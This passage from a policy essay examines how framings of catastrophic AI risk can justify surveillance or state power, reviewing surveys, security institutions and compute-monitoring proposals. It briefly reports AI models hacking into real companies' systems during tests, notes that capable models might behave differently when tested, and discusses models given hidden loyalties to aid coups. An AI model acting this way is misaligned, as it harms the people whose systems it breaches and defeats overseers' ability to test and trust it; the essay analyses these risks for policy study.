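Opinion polls show how much people's answers depend on the question, though they can't identify the effect of a message. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Yet a majority of voters in an April 2026 poll preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. These answers are compatible because the RAND question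 didn't involve giving anything up for American leadership.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses. The researchers had expected the opposite. People who saw AI as beneficial were also more supportive, so perhaps both groups believe AI is powerful and therefore want their own army to have it. But the survey did not randomly assign people to hear warnings about AI, so it can't show that a warning would increase support for military AI.

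### Threat and trust after September 11

The research on terrorism has the same weakness, but it measures something closer to domestic surveillance. Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, surveyed Americans shortly after the September 11 attacks. The more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties. But people with little trust in government were less willing to trade liberty for security, no matter how threatened they felt, and African Americans were much less willing than other groups.

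Davis and Silver measured fear but did not assign it, so people who already favored strong policing may have been more afraid of terrorists. More than half of respondents worried that a bioterrorist attack could affect them or their families, but most still defended most civil liberties, according to Michigan State University. Davis followed public opinion for three years and found that it shifted rapidly, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's description of the resulting book, *Negative Liberty*. A survey taken in the weeks after an attack may therefore be a poor guide to what people will accept later.

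If the finding on trust also applies to AI, a warning would increase support for surveillance mainly among people who trust the government. Surveys about AI regulation have had mixed results on trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) links trust in government to support for slowing or banning advanced AI, but *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers seven countries, finds no link between trust and support for regulation.

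The seven-country study also included an experiment that randomly varied features of proposed AI policies. Respondents preferred government authority over AI to private authority, including for AI used in policing and the military. That might mean they want a civilian regulator to restrain the police, or that they are comfortable with the police running AI systems themselves.

### From survey answers to laws

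In most of these experiments, people read one short text and answered questions immediately. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch let participants move on after 30 seconds. They expect the effects to accumulate as people see more warnings, which is plausible, but people may also get used to warnings or hear good replies to them. Their control group already rated the problem of disinformation at 5.6 out of 7, so further warnings may have little room to increase concern. Researchers would have to survey the same people again weeks later to learn how long an effect lasts.

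Respondents can also agree to a restriction in a questionnaire without having to live under it. Someone who supports "inspection" of social media may object when an officer reads their own messages. Stating a restriction's downsides in the survey question, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Even a real change in public opinion may not change the law, because the people who must be persuaded may be legislators, as they were for Australia's misinformation bill. Officials and legislators may react to a warning differently from adults in an online panel, because they have advisers and sometimes secret information. Abendroth-Dias's research is unusual in including policymakers, regulators and lobbyists.

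### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether warnings of catastrophic AI risk raise support for domestic surveillance. Hoes and Gilardi used such warnings but listed no outcome on surveillance. Bin Oslan asked about government inspection of social media but had no control group without the threat.

A suitable experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign adults to read one of five articles of equal length:

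| Article | Danger | Remedy mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None; explains how companies train AI models | None |
| Loss of control | An AI system that nobody can shut down | None |
| Loss of control, with remedy | The same | Civilian inspectors test the largest models |
| Terrorism | Terrorists who use AI to make a biological weapon | None |
| Terrorism, with remedy | The same | Civilian inspectors test the largest models |

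Both warnings should describe the same number of possible deaths, so that any difference in how people respond comes from the presence of a human enemy, not the scale of the disaster.

Participants would then rate their support for several measures on a seven-point scale, with the main cost of each stated in the question:

- inspections of the largest AI developers by a civilian agency
- police access to private messages, without a warrant, to find people who plan to misuse AI
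- monitoring of groups that protest against AI companies
- military control of the most advanced AI laboratories
- faster development of military AI to stay ahead of China

Half of the participants would read that the FBI would do the monitoring, and half that a new civilian agency would. Many people may not share security experts' concern about who holds a power. In the 2019 survey, Americans gave the military the same average trust score on AI as university researchers, 1.56, according to the Center for the Governance of AI. The researchers should measure trust in government before anyone reads an article, because the article could change that trust.

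The experiment would have to be large. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, each group needs about

16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

people. With the standard deviation of 1.78 and the effect of 0.19 from Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's measure of support for restrictions, this comes to about 1,400 people per group, or 7,000 in all. It would take roughly four times as many to detect a difference of 0.19 between the effects on people with high and low trust in government. Most teams could not afford that, so they should treat the result on trust as exploratory.

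A month later, the researchers should ask the same questions again without showing the articles. They could also invite participants to write to their representative about a real surveillance bill, which takes more effort than ticking a box. A smaller version of the study with legislative staff would help show whether the people who draft laws react the same way.

If the loss-of-control article raised support for inspections but not for reading private messages, safety researchers would have less reason to fear that such warnings build support for surveillance. If only the terrorism article raised support for surveillance, the presence of a human enemy would probably matter more than the size of the disaster. If mentioning inspectors reduced support for surveillance, researchers would have a practical reason to name a remedy whenever they describe the danger.

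A measured effect of zero would also be informative. With 1,400 people per group, its margin of error would be about 0.13 points, so it would rule out an average effect as large as the one Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found, though not a large effect on a small minority. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) suggests that support would start low, in which case a warning could raise it measurably and still leave most Americans opposed.

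## Four proposals for how to describe catastrophic AI risk

People who warn about catastrophic AI risk disagree about how to describe it. Some call it a matter of national security, and others a danger to all of humanity. A third group treats it as an ordinary problem of safety engineering, and a fourth wants warnings to cover what governments might do with AI as well as what AI might do by itself. The choice affects policy because each description suggests who should be in charge.

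### A matter of national security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this description in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He forecasts that superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, will compress decades of military research into a few years. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with far better technology lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He argues that a country a year or two ahead in superintelligence might have a similar advantage over all its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.

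If that forecast is right, it would be strange to leave the technology to a few startups. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that companies cannot keep Chinese spies from stealing their models, and that competition will make them rush the most dangerous steps. He thinks regulation would be too slow, because officials may have to make life-or-death decisions every week for a year on ambiguous evidence. He expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, probably run through contracts like the Pentagon's with Boeing. Congress would fund it, and he suggests that the Senate confirm its leaders.

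His most persuasive argument is that the American government is safer to trust with so much power than AI companies are. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American governments. AI companies' own arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested", he writes, presumably referring to the OpenAI board that fired its chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days. He does not promise that a government project would be competent.

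The same description can support a very different policy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also recommend viewing AI through a "national security lens", but they expect a race for dominance to fail. If a country close to superintelligence loses control of the system, every other country is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate them. Either way, rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, by bombing data centers. A government that understands this should hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety advocate, told Lawfare that a plan to race ahead isn't robust because no country can assume it will have a substantial lead.

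Most of their proposals target foreign projects, smuggled chips and stolen models, and would give the police little new authority over ordinary citizens. Domestically, AI researchers would be the most affected. Aschenbrenner expects "extreme vetting", "constant monitoring" and "reduced freedom to leave" for the core team. These measures might well catch spies, but they would also make it harder for a researcher to warn the public that the project had become unsafe.

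The list of things to secure also has no obvious end. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), another plan for a national effort, warns that Chinese parts in existing supply chains could put "trojan horses" inside American data centers, and that moving production home would take years. This is a reasonable worry about hardware, but a security agency could use the same reasoning to investigate suppliers, then their employees, then the employees' contacts abroad.

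#### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has applied this description to a public institution. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, to study criminal misuse of AI. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

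Ministers said little had changed. In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". But eWeek pointed out that the institute's stated goal at its launch in November 2023 was to "explore all the risks", including social harms. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, complained that the government seemed to be moving from "safety" to "national security", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*.

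The fear of losing control of AI remained after the change. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Security language can therefore cover a danger that has no human enemy, at least when the minister wants it to.

The institute is also not a case of capture. Kyle named fairly specific threats, and the announcement gave the institute no power to search, arrest or compel anyone. In November 2026, the institute's web page for its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still described it as a research organization within the science department. The narrower loss was the institute's work on bias and free speech, where the government itself may be at fault, for example if police use facial recognition that misidentifies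 some groups more often than others. Kyle said that other parts of his department were working on bias, so that research may have continued, but no longer at the best-known public body for AI risk.

Ministers still use the language of defense. On October 12, 2026, the Cabinet Office, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre jointly published *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). In *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026), frontier AI is "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power". Concern about democratic power could justify limits on the state as well as on companies. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading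 a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. If Parliament ever gives the institute compulsory powers, its closeness to the Home Office and the defense ministry will matter much more than it does now.

#### Is a security takeover inevitable?

Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting that the government will take charge, whether or not anyone likes it. A week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Leicht replied in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that such predictions help bring the takeover about. In Leicht's account, prominent people say that security agencies will soon run AI policy. Other organizations, not wanting to be left out, rewrite their proposals in the language of security, and funders follow. The discussion soon turns to how security agencies should take over, with little attention to whether they should.

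Some people who make the prediction would benefit from it. Leicht notes that a startup would find it much harder to displace an established defense contractor than an ordinary software company, so leading AI developers might welcome closer ties with the military. Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, ran Scale AI, which had recently won a large defense contract. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) pointed out that Aschenbrenner is an AI investor. Safety advocates may hope that Republicans who dislike business regulation will accept rules for AI if it is treated as a strategic weapon. None of this shows that the prediction is wrong or insincere.

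Leicht also had evidence that no state takeover was under way in early 2025. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the defense budget. When President Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a response to Aschenbrenner on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his premises about rapid progress and military importance believable but argues that a takeover need not follow from them.

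That evidence is now dated. By the end of 2026, the Pentagon relied on Claude and had blacklisted its developer, and the director of national intelligence was leading a task force on AI. Aschenbrenner had predicted that an alarming demonstration, such as AI autonomously hacking critical systems, would help get Washington's attention, and the summer's break-ins were at least a mild version of that. But no companies have merged into a national project, so events so far fall somewhere between the two forecasts.

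Official reports already described AI as a contest with China in 2019, five years before Aschenbrenner's essays, so it is unclear whether predictions like his were self-fulfilling. Leicht's argument would be stronger with records of officials who changed a policy after reading such predictions.

Leicht's warnings about the consequences don't depend on who caused the shift. Leicht expects secrecy to exclude outside experts from the debate, and calls the change irreversible. "Irreversible" is too strong, but the ratchet effect suggests that any reversal would be slow and incomplete.

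### A danger to humanity as a whole

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why governments often fail to act on threats to everyone's survival. He finished his dissertation on the subject shortly before he died in March 2023. A memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, reproduces the abstracts of his work.

Sears studied macrosecuritization, in which humanity, rather than one nation, is to be protected. Humanity has no parliament to accept or reject a threat claim, so the great powers have to agree among themselves. Within each power, according to Sears, the view that people everywhere face a common danger and should restrain themselves together competes with the view that the nation faces a rival and must stay ahead of it. If the second view wins, states fear the rival more than the danger, and they neglect the danger or make it worse.

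He named three conditions that affect which story prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much domestic influence each story's supporters have, and what political leaders believe about the threat. He then examined three cases.

The first was atomic energy from 1942 to 1946. In June 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority control the most dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither would act first because it did not trust the other to follow. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

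Efforts to ban biological weapons went better. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after joining. Agreeing that a weapon endangered everyone did not guarantee that every country would give it up. Sears's last case was AI since 2014, which he studied as an ongoing rivalry.

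For people worried about losing control of AI, this description has the advantage of being accurate, since a system that nobody can shut down would endanger China as much as the United States. It also names no foreign enemy, so it gives police less reason to look for an enemy's sympathizers at home. Critics who apply Sears's work to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* count 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity". They say that he treats China as the main threat, dismisses a pause in AI development without arguing against it, and underestimates the chance of war. If American AI could destroy China's nuclear deterrent, China might attack before the AI was finished.

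#### Who could act in time?

Supporters of the national security description reply that there is no global police force. If a model escapes or a foreign service steals one, people with security clearances and working relationships will have to respond within hours, and a new international body could take years to build. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that by the time both governments take AI seriously enough to fear it, they will also believe that falling a few months behind could be permanent, and each will expect the other to cheat.

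He is right about emergencies, but negotiations can also move quickly. The American plan for atomic energy went from a first official report to a vote in a United Nations commission within 1946, and it failed because of distrust, not lack of time. Hendrycks and colleagues also give a reason to negotiate, since two countries that can sabotage each other's projects both gain from clear rules about what would provoke an attack. Lewis Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, proposes a similar "common security" arrangement among the great powers for nuclear weapons.

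Security officials can also act first without being in charge. A cyber agency might help stop a runaway model, and a civilian body could decide the following week whether the developer may restart it. The need for speed is a good reason to involve security agencies in stopping the model, but a poor reason to let them decide whether it restarts.

The historical record is still discouraging. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), a study of nuclear weapons and climate change, concludes that no attempt to macrosecuritize either has succeeded. Sears's sympathizers count nuclear nonproliferation and the protection of the ozone layer as at least partial successes. Much depends on how success is defined. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, but those nine have thousands of warheads. Sears counted an attempt as a failure if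 states did not do enough to reduce the danger, so his finding that failures leave humanity in danger is true partly by definition.

#### Who speaks for humanity?

In *Existential security*, a reply to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) argue that even if the great powers agreed, somebody would have to decide what humanity needs, and it would probably be whoever is already powerful. They fear that security in humanity's name would become "the practices of a global security elite".

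Hobson and Corry are also wary of the language of risk, which is usually recommended as calmer than the language of threat. A government responding to a direct threat can at least say what the threat is, but endless conditions might lead to harm someday. If governments treat each one as an emergency, security measures have no natural limit. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might let a small group destroy civilization. In their view, it leads to "pervasive planetary surveillance". Martin (2022) considers the same worry about climate change in *Climate Change and Global Security* and observes that scholars associate securitization with wider executive power, secrecy and a weaker rule of law.

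China's AI safety framework provides some support for this objection. It covers both loss of control over AI and politically sensitive speech, so officials who censor their critics can present themselves as protecting humanity.

Sears wanted mutual restraint among states, not surveillance of their citizens, so his defenders can fairly say that Hobson and Corry describe a misuse of his idea. But the phrase "a danger to humanity" does not rule out that misuse. Anyone who uses it needs to say which remedy they want, and preferably which ones they oppose. They may also struggle to win support, since American respondents ranked existential risk last among messages that would move them to act.

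### An ordinary safety problem

Some researchers want to apply to AI the methods engineers already use for dangerous machines, with as little talk of extinction as possible. These methods start from a decision about how much danger the public will accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces this approach to Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths per million people per year, roughly the risk of everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risks and elected representatives should decide which ones to accept.

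A limit like this becomes a target for each machine. Engineers often use four "safety integrity levels", which limit how often a safety system may fail when it is needed. The last column shows roughly how many tests in a row the system would have to pass to give a tester 95 percent confidence that it meets the level. This number is 3 divided by the highest failure rate allowed.

| Level | Failures allowed | Tests in a row without a failure |
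|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The tests are informative only if they resemble real use. Khlaaf and Myers West therefore reject the idea that a general-purpose model can be "safe" in general. Aviation regulators certify a particular design for particular conditions, and a model's score on a set of puzzles is weak evidence that it can pick out military targets.

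#### Did talk of extinction lower military standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and safety organizations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping engineers' vocabulary while dropping the strict requirements behind it. Their best example is the "safety case", which to an engineer is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one environment. It shows that the system meets a limit that has already been set. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set the limit, which lets developers decide how much danger is acceptable. Military buyers who see the familiar term may assume that the usual engineering work has been done.

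Their main military example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that worked on how to evaluate generative AI. It tested models' general capabilities instead of checking them against limits for particular uses. The Pentagon then replaced it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Meanwhile, the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, had advised against commercial models for operational use because of their "inherent security vulnerabilities".

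This is good evidence that the vocabulary has changed and that the Pentagon departed from traditional safety engineering, but weaker evidence that fear of extinction was the reason. Khlaaf and Myers West blame both existential risk and the arms race with China, but the officials who wanted to move faster mostly talked about the race. Hegseth's memorandum said that moving too slowly was worse than imperfect alignment. Vice President JD Vance said in early 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Neither was worried about extinction, and many people who are worried about it want the military to slow down. The criticism fits some companies better, because they warn that AI could be catastrophic and also argue that America must build it first.

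#### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet, which changed the world but took decades to do so because people and institutions adapt slowly. This gives society time to put defenses in place. For example, a request for a persuasive email often looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, so the best defense against AI-written scams may be a better spam filter. They call this approach resilience. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organizations, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

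This position is attractive to anyone worried about capture. A spam filter or a software update gives no one the authority to read private messages. The people in charge are mostly engineers, courts and civilian regulators, and there is no emergency to justify exceptional powers.

The main objection is that these methods may not work for systems more capable than any before. Engineers learn from accidents, which is impossible if an accident kills everyone. They also rely on tests, but a sufficiently capable model, unlike a bridge, might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Nobody can run 30,000 realistic tests of whether a superintelligent system would try to escape. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that change will be slow, but that would be little comfort if they turned out to be wrong.

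Khlaaf and Myers West answer some of this well with a rule from traditional safety engineering: a system can't be used until someone shows that it meets its safety limit. Uncertainty about a powerful model would therefore count against deploying it. Applied consistently, this rule could be stricter than what many AI companies now promise. But it mainly governs how people use a finished system, and a capable model might do harm before anyone has approved it for use.

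The break-ins of summer 2026 support both sides. Models entered real companies' computers during tests, before any customer was involved, which is hard to fit into a method built around approved uses. Yet a setup mistake had connected the Claude models' tests to the internet. An ordinary hazard analysis would have covered what happens if the barrier fails, and a second barrier might have stopped the intrusions. Khlaaf and Myers West call fears about AI's autonomous capabilities speculative. That is no longer true, at least for hacking, though the remedy could still be ordinary.

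### A danger that includes governments

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a catastrophe that warnings about terrorists and runaway machines tend to leave out. A few people, such as executives of an AI company, generals or the head of state, might use AI to seize control of a country.

They argue that coups have been difficult because a would-be dictator needs soldiers to obey, civil servants to keep the country running and police to control the crowds, and any of them can refuse. AI that did this work would remove that protection. They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model that is later used in many parts of the government or army. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems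 for itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than everyone else combined.

Under the remedies that follow from this, developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, even if their own executives or the president asked. Independent auditors would check the models for hidden loyalties. No single official or company would control all of the military's AI, and legislators and courts would know what the most advanced systems could do.

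South Korea shows why the danger is realistic. The Constitutional Court said martial law ended quickly partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines programmed to obey the president would have carried out those orders fully.

Aschenbrenner shares much of this fear. He writes that AI executives might gain the power to overthrow the US government, and that a dictator with an obedient robot army would no longer have to fear rebellion. He concludes that the US government should control superintelligence because American checks and balances have lasted for centuries. Davidson and colleagues would reply that those checks depend partly on people who can refuse orders, and that a centralized project staffed mostly by AI would weaken them.

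Some safety advocates object that naming government officials among the threats will alienate them, when any serious policy needs officials to pass laws, inspect laboratories and negotiate with other countries. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic makes the objection hard to dismiss, since an organization that talked openly about a possible coup by the president could expect treatment at least as bad.

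There are two fairly good replies. First, the proposed rules are symmetrical, so they would also protect officials from ambitious executives and from one another. A senator who trusts the current president may not trust the next one. Second, officials already accept many rules that assume they might misbehave, such as audits, warrants and legislative approval of military budgets, so someone can propose another without accusing anybody. This approach may work best in countries where ministers already describe AI as a question of democratic power. It would probably do little to reassure a government that regards its critics as traitors.

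Leaving governments out is also a problem. When researchers warn only about terrorists and rogue machines, they don't count officials among the threats, and the natural remedy is to give the state more control. Naming misuse of power as one of the catastrophes makes it easier to ask who will supervise the officials given that control.

But fear of a coup is also easy to exploit, as Turkey's mass arrests after the failed coup of 2016 suggest. A president could accuse an AI company, a rival party or a group of safety researchers of planning to seize power with AI, and demand access to their messages as evidence. An AI company could use the same fear to resist inspections, by calling every one the first step toward tyranny. Davidson and colleagues' approach is safer when it targets specific acts, such as secretly training a model to be loyal to someone, than when it is used to search for disloyal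 people.

### How the descriptions compare

People can combine these descriptions. A researcher might ask intelligence agencies to stop the theft of models, engineers to set limits for each use and legislators to prevent an AI-enabled coup, while believing that all of humanity is in danger. Anyone who combines them still needs to state clearly which body gets which power, because each description can be used for other purposes in a different way.

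| Description | Who is threatened | Who should act | How it could be captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | The nation | Military and intelligence agencies | Officials treat critics, or researchers with foreign colleagues, as security risks |
| Danger to humanity | Everyone | The great powers, by agreement | Powerful states claim to speak for humanity and set no limit on surveillance |
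| Ordinary safety problem | People whom a particular system could harm | Engineers, civilian regulators and elected representatives | Companies and armies keep the vocabulary but lower the standards, or censors call unwelcome speech a safety hazard |
| Danger that includes governments | Citizens and democratic institutions | Legislators, courts, auditors and developers, as checks on one another | Leaders accuse their opponents of plotting a coup, or companies use fear of the state to avoid inspection |

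## Safety policies that need surveillance or secrecy, and how to limit them

A researcher can describe catastrophic AI risk carefully and still ask for a power that officials could easily abuse. Any rule on dangerous AI has to be enforced, which means collecting information about computers, companies or people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most extreme case for such checks, arguing that humanity might survive some inventions only if governments watched everybody all the time.

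### Could a technology require total surveillance?

Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, metal and a battery. His argument has five steps:

1. If technology keeps advancing, someone may eventually discover an easy way to cause mass destruction.
2. A few people would use it, even at the cost of their own lives. Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million.
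3. Other defenses would not reliably stop them. Secrets leak, the ingredients may be everywhere, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Even halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent.
4. The state would therefore have to notice an attacker's preparations and intervene in time.
5. The warning might come only hours or days ahead, so the state would have to build the system before it knew of a specific danger.

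In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis," Nick Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would flag suspicious behavior for officers to review. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

Bostrom does not recommend building such a surveillance system. He regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false, and he does not say whether the benefits of the surveillance would outweigh the harm. A commenter made this point in his defense under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that criticizes him.

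Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, a surveillance system that caught every plotter could wrongly flag at most one other person in 10,000 to stay within that ratio. That accuracy might be possible if preparing an attack looked unusual, but in Bostrom's example it would look much like repairing a lamp.

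Bostrom himself raises the more familiar objection, which is abuse. A despot could use the tags to prevent a rebellion. Even a decent government that built the system and left it switched off would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use, and showing officials only the information they need. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a forum post whose author admits to being unsure, concludes that universal surveillance is not a good idea as things stand, partly because of the risk of permanent totalitarian rule.

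Surveillance might also create some of the people it is supposed to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian states radicalize people who then want to destroy everything. Ye Wenjie is a character in a Chinese novel who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, but the number of people who want mass destruction can surely change. Ćirković would rather map dangerous technologies and steer research away from them, although a good map might also help an attacker. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making scenarios like Bostrom's more likely. According to a summary of Hanson's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he also warns against relying too much on governance.

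Bostrom's argument applies less to AI than it may seem to. He separates dangers posed by lone attackers from those posed by powerful rivals under pressure to compete, and a footnote puts a race to build superintelligence in the second group. He thinks stronger domestic surveillance could easily make such rivalries worse. A camera around every citizen's neck would not stop a company or an army from losing control of a system in its own data center. The argument is stronger for AI that helps one person make a pathogen, but even there Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and identity checks on people who buy biotechnology supplies.

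### What current proposals would have to watch

Most current proposals would monitor chips and companies, which is far less intrusive than monitoring everyone, but each would still produce information that someone could misuse.

| Proposal | What someone must observe | Who would hold the data | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring large computing clusters | Where chips are and what they run | Data center owners and inspectors | Reading customers' work, or switching off a service officials dislike |
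| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who rents computing power and who owns the renter | Cloud companies and the Commerce Department | Treating foreign ties as grounds for suspicion |
| Limits on openly released models | Test results, then who hosts or downloads copies | Testing agencies and hosting sites | Secret vetoes, or searches of private computers |
| Incident reports | Faults, logs and perhaps users' accounts | Developers and the agency that receives the reports | Files on critics |
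| An international agreement | Chips, and the work of AI researchers | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Theft of trade secrets, or surveillance of scientists |

#### Computing clusters

The strictest detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress toward superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

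By their figures, 16 chips would need about two years to reach the banned level. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would need little more than a day, so occasional inspections would be useless. The draft therefore provides for continuous checks, with on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and reruns of the work operators declare. Rerunning a public chatbot's work could expose people's conversations. The draft also permits devices that switch chips off remotely, under a council that the United States and China would lead at first.

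#### Cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who train large AI models that could help hackers. In March 2025 the AI policy database AGORA still listed the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

A different rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters of advanced chips now need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips. The rule is fairly careful because it depends on where a company or its parent is headquartered, not on a customer's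 nationality. It should not cover a Chinese student who rents one chip.

#### An international agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for countries to check on one another. The three technical ones are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The proposal would cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would exempt hobbyists and most university laboratories.

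Scher and colleagues set their own threshold much lower, and might have to lower it further, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop below one chip within three years, and inspectors would eventually need to monitor home computers. They consider such monitoring wrong and perhaps impossible, so they would restrict research as well. But enforcing those restrictions would mean watching researchers, and they think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

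They admit that governments could abuse this system, but argue that leaving superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people would be worse. That is a fair comparison if superintelligence is close. They are less convincing when they use precedent to reassure readers, because one of their examples is that the US government "already conducts extensive surveillance (including against U.S. persons)".

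### Security officials and defenders of open models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes the conflict this has caused in the United States. The security officials have a strong argument, because they accepted the release of Claude Fable 5 only after Anthropic showed them how its filters made the model refuse dangerous requests, and users of an open model can train such protections away.

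Defenders of open models fear that restrictions will leave a powerful technology under the control of the state and a few companies. Leicht sympathizes with them and would accept more misuse for wider access, but expects them to lose. Officials want certainty, but companies can usually offer only probabilities. That demand can extend to closed models too, since a customer may get around the filters and a thief may steal the weights.

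According to Leicht, Executive Order 14409 has the National Security Agency (NSA) define which models count as a national security matter. The government then has about four weeks to examine a model before release, and it plans to classify the designations. An agency could delay a release for months without formally refusing it, and outsiders would not know why.

Leicht advises defenders of open models to accept part of the security argument. They could fund research on removing dangerous abilities so thoroughly that users can't train them back in, and tests to prove that the removal worked. Leicht also wants Congress to legislate soon, civilian agencies to stay involved, and independent evaluators to become better at testing models than the NSA.

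Leicht expects restrictions to accumulate with every crisis. The November chip rule is partial evidence against this, because it formally removed an export-control category for model weights. However, the government had already said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the larger rule that created the category.

### Limits that have worked or failed

#### Give the data to a civilian body

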